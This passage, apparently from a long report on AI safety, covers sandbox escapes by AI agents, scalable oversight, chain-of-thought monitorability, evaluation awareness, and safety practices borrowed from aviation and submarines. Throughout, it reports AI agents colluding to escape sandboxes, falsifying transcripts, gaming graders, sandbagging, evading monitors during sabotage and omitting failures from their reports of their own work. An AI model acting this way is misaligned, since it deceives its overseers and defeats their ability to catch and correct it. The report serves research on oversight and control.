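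Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the July attack was "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get."

### The optimistic reading

Optimists predicted that weak systems would fail in survivable ways before strong ones could fail fatally. So far they have been right, and nobody is known to have died. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later, and Anthropic found incidents of its own the next day. If California's account is correct, OpenAI also went from missing an escape for days in July to detecting one within minutes in September.

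Some of the models' own conduct also supports the optimists. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and did not join in. One reasoned that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical. We won't." Others argued against particular tactics, and a few acted to stop a transfer of private data. Alignment training therefore restrained some agents after the sandbox had failed. But it restrained them individually, and about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined in. One agent that had objected to running unauthorised code went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

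The incidents therefore support the claim that people get to see failures they can survive. They provide much less clear evidence on whether people learn enough from such failures, which is the most important question in the dispute over first attempts.

### Would anyone notice a more capable system?

The agents of 2026 were easy to notice once somebody looked. They crashed a shared service, set off alarms and wrote down their plans in readable language. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. The table lists only failures that people detected, so an AI that hid successfully would not appear in it.

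Agents have shown early signs of concealment on a small scale. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, while trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly believed existed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. A more skilled AI with a reason to fear people might put the same effort into fooling them.

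The agents also had the narrow aim of passing a test, and much of their activity ended when their runs did. Anthropic saw no sign in its cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI could still shut down its models and lock away their weights, so the correction channel still worked, but it was never tested against a system determined to stop people from using it.

The escapes are also limited evidence for pessimism. OpenAI had not run its best monitors on the July tests, and Anthropic and AISI had left internet access on, so none of these cases tested the strongest containment people can build. OpenAI's exercise before its October restart came closer. Its agents still escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, but the company says it found no route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

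## Can people supervise a system more capable than themselves?

Somebody has to judge whether an AI's work is acceptable, both to train it and to catch it misbehaving. Optimists think people can do this even for an AI far more capable than they are, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a long series of trial divisions to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, a sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check.

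Checking an answer is harder when its effects appear late. If an AI proposes a new pension system for a country, evidence of whether it works will emerge over thirty years. The people who have to accept or reject it now can judge only whether it sounds sensible. Developers who train a model on such plans can't wait thirty years to grade each one either, so they would end up rewarding plans that look good.

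It is also harder to check that something is absent than that it is present. You can check the factors of 8,051 with one multiplication, but a reviewer who finds no flaws in 100,000 lines of code hasn't shown that the code is safe. Someone hiding a flaw there might need only a line or two, so in this kind of work the author has an easier job than the checker.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems. Researchers have proposed several since 2018, and most replace a judgment people can't make with smaller ones they can.

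### Debate, weak labels and chains of supervisors

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a 300-page contract allows a rent increase. One AI argues that it does, and an equally capable AI argues that it doesn't. Each quotes clauses and attacks the other's claims for several rounds. The tenant then picks a winner, and training rewards the AI that won. The tenant never has to read the whole contract, because the debaters narrow the dispute to a clause short enough to check. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

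Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate in 2023 with people in every role. The debaters could read a long story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations. Judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This is a little worrying, because a person who asks one chatbot for advice is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

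In 2024 experiments with language models, debate also worked better than consultancy. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly improved on letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. A superintelligence would also reason better than its judges, and there is weaker evidence that debate can make up for a gap in reasoning than for a gap in knowledge.

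In weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested in 2023, a strong model trains on labels from a weak model that makes many mistakes. The strong model often becomes more accurate than the weak one, because it has already learned a lot about the subject and the labels mainly specify the task. Researchers compare its accuracy with the weak model's and with what it would reach if trained on perfect labels, and measure how much of the gap between those two it recovers. For example, if the weak model gets 60 percent right and the strong model would get 90 percent with perfect labels, a strong model that gets 75 percent with the weak labels has recovered half the gap.

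In this experiment, the weak model represents people and the strong model represents a superintelligence. The danger is that the strong model may also learn to predict the weak model's mistakes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many examples, but if people consistently approve of flattering falsehoods, a strong model can match their labels best by flattering them.

These methods may fail if the gap between supervisor and system is too wide. Developers could then use a chain, in which people check a slightly more capable AI, which checks a slightly more capable one, and so on. A chain makes each check easier but adds more places where it can break. If each check works 95 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that ten in a row all work is

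0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each check has a 99 percent chance of working, the chance that they all work is 90 percent. A failure early in the chain can also do lasting damage, because an AI with bad aims that passes its check then checks the next AI.

### Four games between guards and attackers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", which stands for the supervisor, and an attacker they called "Houdini". They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated D points below an opponent should win this share of games:

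1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player should win one game in 11, or about 9 percent.

Each model received separate ratings as a guard and as an attacker in each game. Its rating for general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

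| Game | What the guard must do | Who gained more from general ability | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players by discussion and voting | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds without seeing the source text | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that an attacker has put in a program | Attackers | 10.0% |
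| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation of five months | Guards | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure in the table, 51.7 percent, but this is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who moved at random would almost never win. All four figures assume that the developers use a chain with the best number of steps for that game, and the figures fall further as the gap grows.

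The details are somewhat more encouraging. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, an attacker had to write a fault that passed the program's ordinary tests, gave a wrong answer on one chosen input and escaped the guard's notice. Stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their faults worked; their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

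Wargames is the least realistic of the four games. A third model narrated the story and judged whether the AI had escaped, and it kept inventing the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The strongest of the 14 models was also only 274 points above the weakest, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from fitted lines. The ranking of the games and the direction of the trends are more reliable than the percentages.

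The mathematics also shows that a chain can help only if the game already favours the guards. Suppose a system is 1,000 points more capable than the people overseeing it, and skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. If the game favours guards by 600 points, the attacker is still 400 ahead, so a single direct check works 9 percent of the time. With five steps of 200 points each, the guard is 400 ahead at every step, and all five work 62 percent of the time. If the game favours neither side, a direct check works 0.3 percent of the time and the five-step chain only 0.08 percent.

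Developers might also have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of AI. If every repetition carried a 10 percent risk of permanently losing control, the chance that people were still in control would fall below half after the seventh.

### What newer experiments found

Results since then are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports debate for the narrow purpose of grading a stronger model's answers during training. It also reviews earlier work in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes reported nonexistent problems.

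*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but made two stronger judges slightly worse. Weak judges apparently find an agreed conclusion easier to verify than a clever argument. However, cooperation removes the opponent meant to expose lies, so two models with the same blind spot could confidently give the judge a wrong answer.

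The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main finding, though the results varied between AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. If the finding holds up, it is encouraging for the judgments people make themselves but discouraging for long chains, where AIs make every judgment after the first.

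*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* relies on checks instead of persuasion. The supervisor accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one in two and the checks are independent, ten of them let through about one false claim in 1,000. This would be excellent protection where such checks can be designed, but nobody knows how to design them for a pension plan.

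### Training good aims and reading internal states

Supervision would matter less if the system already had good aims. Developers also want it to accept correction, in case they have got those aims slightly wrong. These goals can conflict, because an AI committed to an aim has a reason to resist changes that would stop it from pursuing that aim. Developers cannot write either quality directly into a network, so they choose training data carefully and reward the behaviour they want.

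In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that this kind of training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the proposed fixes can be relied on yet. His alarm carries more weight than a lifelong pessimist's would, because in 2022 he was answering Yudkowsky's pessimism. He is on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

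Some measurements show newer models behaving better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model that September, reports a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and suspects better training was the reason. But it also admitted that its pre-release checks had failed to reveal how severe the misalignment behind its models' break-ins was.

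Supervisors could also try to read a model's aims from the network itself. An activation probe is a simple formula that does this on a small scale. To build a probe for lying, for example, researchers record the numbers inside a network while it lies on request and again while it tells the truth. They then fit a formula that separates the two sets and apply it to new cases.

OpenAI uses probes as the first of several layers of monitoring, followed by models that review an agent's reasoning and actions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI says this system would have caught the Hugging Face agents well before the break-in. A model can't defeat probes just by choosing its words carefully, but researchers can fit probes only to kinds of misbehaviour they already know about.

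### Models that reveal less of their reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" gives supervisors a convenient way to look for bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended using it but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models still struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which is reassuring because it makes bad intentions harder to hide there (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*).

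Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It scored 60.9 percent on controlling its own written reasoning, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Astra was also less likely to write down anything incriminating. In some tests it deliberately performed badly without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

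OpenAI notes that it mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, so they show what Astra can do but provide little evidence of what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. But Astra's alignment results may look better partly because it is harder to monitor. If the flags in OpenAI's simulation relied partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better.

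Part of the concern is about Astra's design, a "looped Transformer" that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word, so it can do more work without writing anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

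OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes help a model reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over the reasoning it writes. The paper predicts that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. However, Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors, and that a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes less. Companies could therefore keep some ability to monitor their models by paying for more computing.

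The UK's AISI reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take six minutes.

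AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). When AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

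Seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the reviewer missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many records there were or why the reviewer did worse with the reasoning, and in other studies the reasoning has helped monitors. The model's excuses may have persuaded the reviewer, much as consultants misled judges in the early debate experiments. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure.

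### Does the model know it is a test?

In November OpenAI measured how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. According to Exame, they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of runs of one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real sessions OpenAI analysed from Codex, its programming tool. The models can evidently tell tests from real work, though not reliably.

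Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one 83.7 percent of the time. It would misbehave in about one test in six, so ten independent tests would catch it with 83 percent probability. If it suspected a test 99 percent of the time, ten tests would catch it with only 10 percent probability. Developers could run more tests, but that won't help if the model recognises something all the tests share. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does, so the true rates of suspicion may be higher.

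Tests can still reveal problems, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the model's planned October release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but not good enough at staying within its authority or telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also been more deceptive in internal tests.

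OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and planned to find the cause of the deceptive behaviour and reward correct behaviour in training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

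OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a release that its competitors would have noticed. The model behaved badly during testing and the tests detected it, which is how optimists expect development to go. But the next model still did not always report its work honestly, and its better test results are harder to interpret because it more often appears to recognize that it is being tested.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

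If people can't supervise a superintelligence unaided, they could ask AI to invent better methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early attempt. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude working on weak-to-strong training recovered 97 percent of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers had recovered 23 percent in seven. But some of the copies gamed the scoring. An unsigned summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, says that one looked for the correct labels on the server that graded it, and that the gains did not carry over beyond the laboratory.

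In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported a more careful study from an Anthropic fellowship. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model in runs of about 30 minutes.

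The scoring was harder to game. Each method was scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each test, so improving a model from 40 to 91 percent scored 85 percent. If the model failed to improve on any one of several tests, the method's combined score was zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model less capable. A monitor read each method's code before training, and the researchers kept back a further test that the agents never saw.

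The AI's best methods reduced all ten failures on the hidden tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic says they closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 percent for the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and no chance to improve it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also found that methods developed against only one test did not generalise, so judging alignment by a single number is risky.

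This is the best evidence so far that AI can do useful alignment research. But the target models were mostly tiny, and none was trying to outwit the researchers. "Deception" meant stating, under pressure, something the model knew to be false, which is very different from pretending to be aligned for months. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could test whether a fix had worked. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to judge, because its errors may go unnoticed. Working out what a model secretly knows is such a task, and it matters more for a superintelligence than flattery does.

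Handing alignment research to AI therefore looks circular, because developers need the research to make AI trustworthy but can't rely on it unless the AI that did it is already trustworthy. They can avoid this problem where a good hidden test exists, since nobody had to trust Claude to see that its methods worked. Developers must trust the test instead, but they can examine it themselves.

Where no such test exists, developers first need to trust the AI's account of its own work. A habit of leaving out failed experiments would be enough to mislead them, even if the AI had no secret ambitions. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on honest reporting and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse, so developers can't assume that current models report their work honestly.

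People also have less and less time to check AI work. By late 2026 the average OpenAI researcher was managing AI work equivalent to almost six eight-hour days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, according to Inc. Russia's account of a letter from AISI to the British prime minister. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of that work. AISI warns that companies may have to leave the checking to other AIs, and that errors those AIs miss could affect the next generation of models.

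Developers could still make progress by giving AI the parts of alignment research that have good tests and using the results to make the next model somewhat more trustworthy. To find out how far they can rely on AI reviewers for the rest, they could plant 100 errors in research papers and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers found only 60, developers would know not to rely on them alone. Finding 99 would justify more trust, but only for the kinds of error that people had thought to plant.

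## Which safety practices have worked, and can AI developers use them?

Airlines, the US Navy's submarines and a small piece of verified software called seL4 have all reached a level of reliability that AI developers would like to match. They used different methods, some of which AI developers could copy much more easily than others.

### Airlines: investigate, then make everyone fix it

From 1968 to 1977, about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. From 2018 to 2022, the rate was one in 13.7 million, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, so flying had become about 39 times safer.

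This is partly due to better engines and navigation, and partly to how the industry handles accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airlines and the regulator, investigates crashes. It can only recommend changes, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can turn a recommendation into a binding order, and an aircraft that doesn't comply may not fly.

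In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no good way to warn TWA's. The FAA soon required large airliners to carry an alarm that warns of rising ground. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses, so that pilots could admit mistakes to an agency that could not punish them.

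The system still fails when the regulator hesitates. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA calculated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the planes keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

### SUBSAFE: no evidence, no dive

The submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving trials on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably burst and that the spray had disabled electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air apparently froze and blocked the lines. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, as many as it could without delaying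 the ship. Of those, 14 percent were substandard, which would mean about 400 substandard joints across the whole submarine.

The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme the same year. It covers only keeping the sea out of a submarine and getting back to the surface if the sea gets in. For every part that matters to either, the Navy requires a record of a measurement or test that someone else can check. Without that record it won't certify the work, however skilled the workers were. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a requirement, and may choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved. Another office audits both the manager and the technical authority.

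The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. Many of the earlier losses involved much cruder boats, so SUBSAFE can't explain the whole improvement. But when USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005, its hull held and the crew brought it to the surface, although one sailor died. SUBSAFE doesn't cover navigation, so it couldn't have prevented the collision.

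### seL4: a program with a proof

An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a mathematical proof that the seL4 kernel meets a written specification, a method called formal verification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. In the process, they found more than a hundred faults that testing had missed. Later proofs showed that, in certain configurations, the kernel stops programs from altering data without permission.

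The US military research agency DARPA tried seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. It gave professional hackers control of the camera software and asked them to break into the rest of the aircraft's computer, but they couldn't.

The original proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and some hand-written code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors could leak protected data because of how the chips were designed, which no proof about a kernel's code would have caught. The proof also doesn't check whether people have granted the right access rights. If an engineer gives a program an internet connection by mistake, even a perfect kernel will let the program use it. seL4 might have made OpenAI's July escape harder, since the agents used unknown software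 flaws, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the September escape, which began with a configuration error.

### Which parts can AI developers copy?

| | Airlines | SUBSAFE | seL4 | Leading AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ways to fail | Decades of crashes and near misses | Flooding, failure to surface | Any departure from the specification | Cheating and escapes, but hidden aims are hard to study |
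| Margin | Spare engines and controls | A hull that survives below its permitted depth | None needed if the assumptions hold | Several safeguards, with no agreed way to measure the margin |
| Who can say no | The regulator | The technical authority | The proof checker | Mostly the developer |
| Chances to learn | Millions of flights | Decades of inspections | Every failed attempt at a proof | Many with weak systems, perhaps none after a fatal failure |

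Incident reporting is the easiest practice to copy, but it isn't enough. AISI's agents attacked outsiders even after OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in. Airlines also report incidents, but an authority can make every operator fix the problem before the next flight.

Safety margins are harder for AI developers to use. An engineer can design a beam to hold three times its expected load because load can be measured, but there is no unit for how much intelligence a sandbox can contain. The closest substitute is to test the sandbox by having a more capable AI than the one it will contain attack it. This works for every model except the most capable one, for which no stronger attacker exists. For that model, developers could give the attackers unfair advantages, such as the sandbox's source code or an accomplice inside, much as DARPA gave its hackers a foothold in the helicopter's computer system.

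SUBSAFE's technical authority belongs to the Navy, so the power to stop work can sit inside an organization, provided that people with a deadline can't override it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development, which an internal advisory group may examine and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that group could stop a profitable launch against the chief executive's wishes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned this autumn and argued that rules achieve little without a strong safety culture.

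Nobody can deliberately recreate the opportunities airlines had to learn. Airlines improved their safety record by learning from crashes that killed thousands of people, and after each crash they could fix other aircraft.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the method comes from safety-critical industries. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must show that the platform is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

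*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system wouldn't cause one even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The arguments get harder to check in roughly that order. For a weak chatbot, the argument from inability is enough. That argument doesn't work for a superintelligence, and if premise 1 of the pessimistic argument is right, neither does the argument from control. The developer would then have to argue that the superintelligence is aligned or rely on the judgment of other AIs.

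On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, pausing a run automatically after a serious alert, and blocking a model that too often recognises when it is being tested. They also say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions there. The guidelines don't cover how a company uses a model after training. By November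 OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but outsiders can't yet judge how good they are.

Safety engineers start by defining the system's boundary and the conditions in which people will use it. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that anyone knows how to do this for a highly capable AI. An oil platform stays inside its boundary, but OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to stay inside theirs, ended up on Hugging Face's servers. Engineers also usually consider only the intended use and not deliberate misuse, which makes little sense if the system itself might misuse its access.

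*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects to using safety cases to decide how fast AI develops. One objection is that blocking only dangerous releases may be too late, like waiting to brake until the car is near a cliff. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this because they apply during training. The stronger objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so under commercial pressure a dangerous model may be approved on the basis of a weak case.

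Safety cases have failed for machines simpler than AI systems. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that it left more than 40 percent of the hazards open, and that people had treated the work as a formality because the aircraft had flown safely for 30 years.

A safety case is still useful because it makes people write down what they are relying on. In a safety case for its July tests, OpenAI would have had to state that the agents couldn't reach the internet. Staff had watched an agent reach it in May, so an honest reviewer who had the report of that incident would have had to reject the case.

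### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Some researchers want to go further and require proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In 2024, a larger group that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions meet the specification according to the model.

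Such schemes have the same problem as the judge program that Melo and colleagues proposed, which is that nobody can write a specification for "harmless". Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI's real-world safety mathematically, and hopes instead for clear arguments that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit.

Engineers could perhaps prove that a machine for making DNA to order produces only sequences that two licensed biologists have digitally signed. A program can check signatures, and the proof would hold however clever the AI placing the order is. It wouldn't stop the AI from persuading the biologists to sign. Proofs of most properties people know how to prove can rule out a particular way of escaping a sandbox but don't show what the AI wants, so proof is more useful for containment than for alignment.

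AI could also make proofs much less work to produce. At seL4's rate of 23 lines of proof per line of code, a proof as long as the 17-million-line Riemann proof would cover about 740,000 lines of software. The real figure would probably be lower, because bigger programs tend to need more proof per line. Still, verifying a whole sandbox no longer looks absurd, though people would have to write the specification.

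### Safeguards that survive lapses

People stop applying safeguards, sometimes only for an afternoon. Suppose a company has to apply a safeguard to 1,000 training runs a year, and its staff forget it on average once in 10,000 runs. The chance of at least one lapse in 20 years is 86 percent. If a second safeguard independently catches 99 percent of lapses, the chance that at least one gets past it falls to about 2 percent. A plan that fails after a single lapse is therefore a bad plan for anything people must control for decades, even if it would work when followed perfectly.

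From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry that made castings for submarine hulls falsified strength test results for about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy. SUBSAFE's requirement for evidence didn't expose this because the paperwork looked complete. No hull is known to have failed, presumably because the designers had allowed a generous safety margin.

AI monitoring is prone to lapses because it is expensive. At OpenAI, it adds an estimated 20 percent to the cost of the computing being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After a year without incidents, someone will suggest saving money by checking only a sample.

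Alignment has an advantage here because an AI that really has good aims will still have them if someone forgets to secure its sandbox. But a lapse during training could leave it with lasting bad aims, and people might not notice.

### Could preventing small failures cause a larger one?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures may do more harm than good. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher and fall further, so you shouldn't. For AI, the argument has four premises:

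1. A serious failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. You shouldn't do something that you expect to make things worse.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose AI has a weak stage, in which a failure does 1 unit of harm, and a strong stage, in which a failure does 100. Without a safeguard, the weak stage fails 90 percent of the time and people then abandon the project. If they get through to the strong stage, it always fails. The expected harm is

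0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

A safeguard that reduces failures in the weak stage to 50 percent but does nothing in the strong stage raises the expected harm to 50.5 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100). The other half of the failures now happen in the strong stage, where each does 100 times as much harm.

If the safeguard also works in the strong stage, reducing the chance of failure there to 10 percent, the expected harm is 5.5, about half what it was with no safeguard. With these numbers, the safeguard is worth having as long as the chance of failure in the strong stage is below about 21 percent.

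The result also changes if people carry on after a small failure. They then reach the strong stage either way, so the expected harm is 100.9 without the safeguard and 100.5 with it. The safeguard is slightly better because it prevents some small failures and has no effect on the large one. The argument therefore depends on people stopping after small failures, or at least slowing down or learning from them.

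Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that safety might improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people, that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and that even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, danger will sometimes get ahead. Those are good reasons to expect failures, but airlines also depend on fallible people and became 39 times safer. Another reply is to limit the harm from failures instead of preventing them. Cappelen and colleagues object that undoing damage takes much more precision than causing it, but accept that some measures both prevent failures and limit their harm, just as handles on a rock face make the climb safer and give a falling climber something to grab.

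They reject the hope that repeated failures will teach people enough, because if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it should be a bad idea on every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while an AI company that has an accident still has its model and the knowledge it used to build it.

Their argument also concerns disasters, which they define as events that kill at least 10,000 people. It fits ordinary incidents best when a company removes the symptoms and leaves the cause. If developers train a model until its visible cheating disappears but its tendency to cheat remains, they can go on to build more powerful models without having removed the danger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, so that failure did slow development for a while.

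### An easy problem that people could still fail

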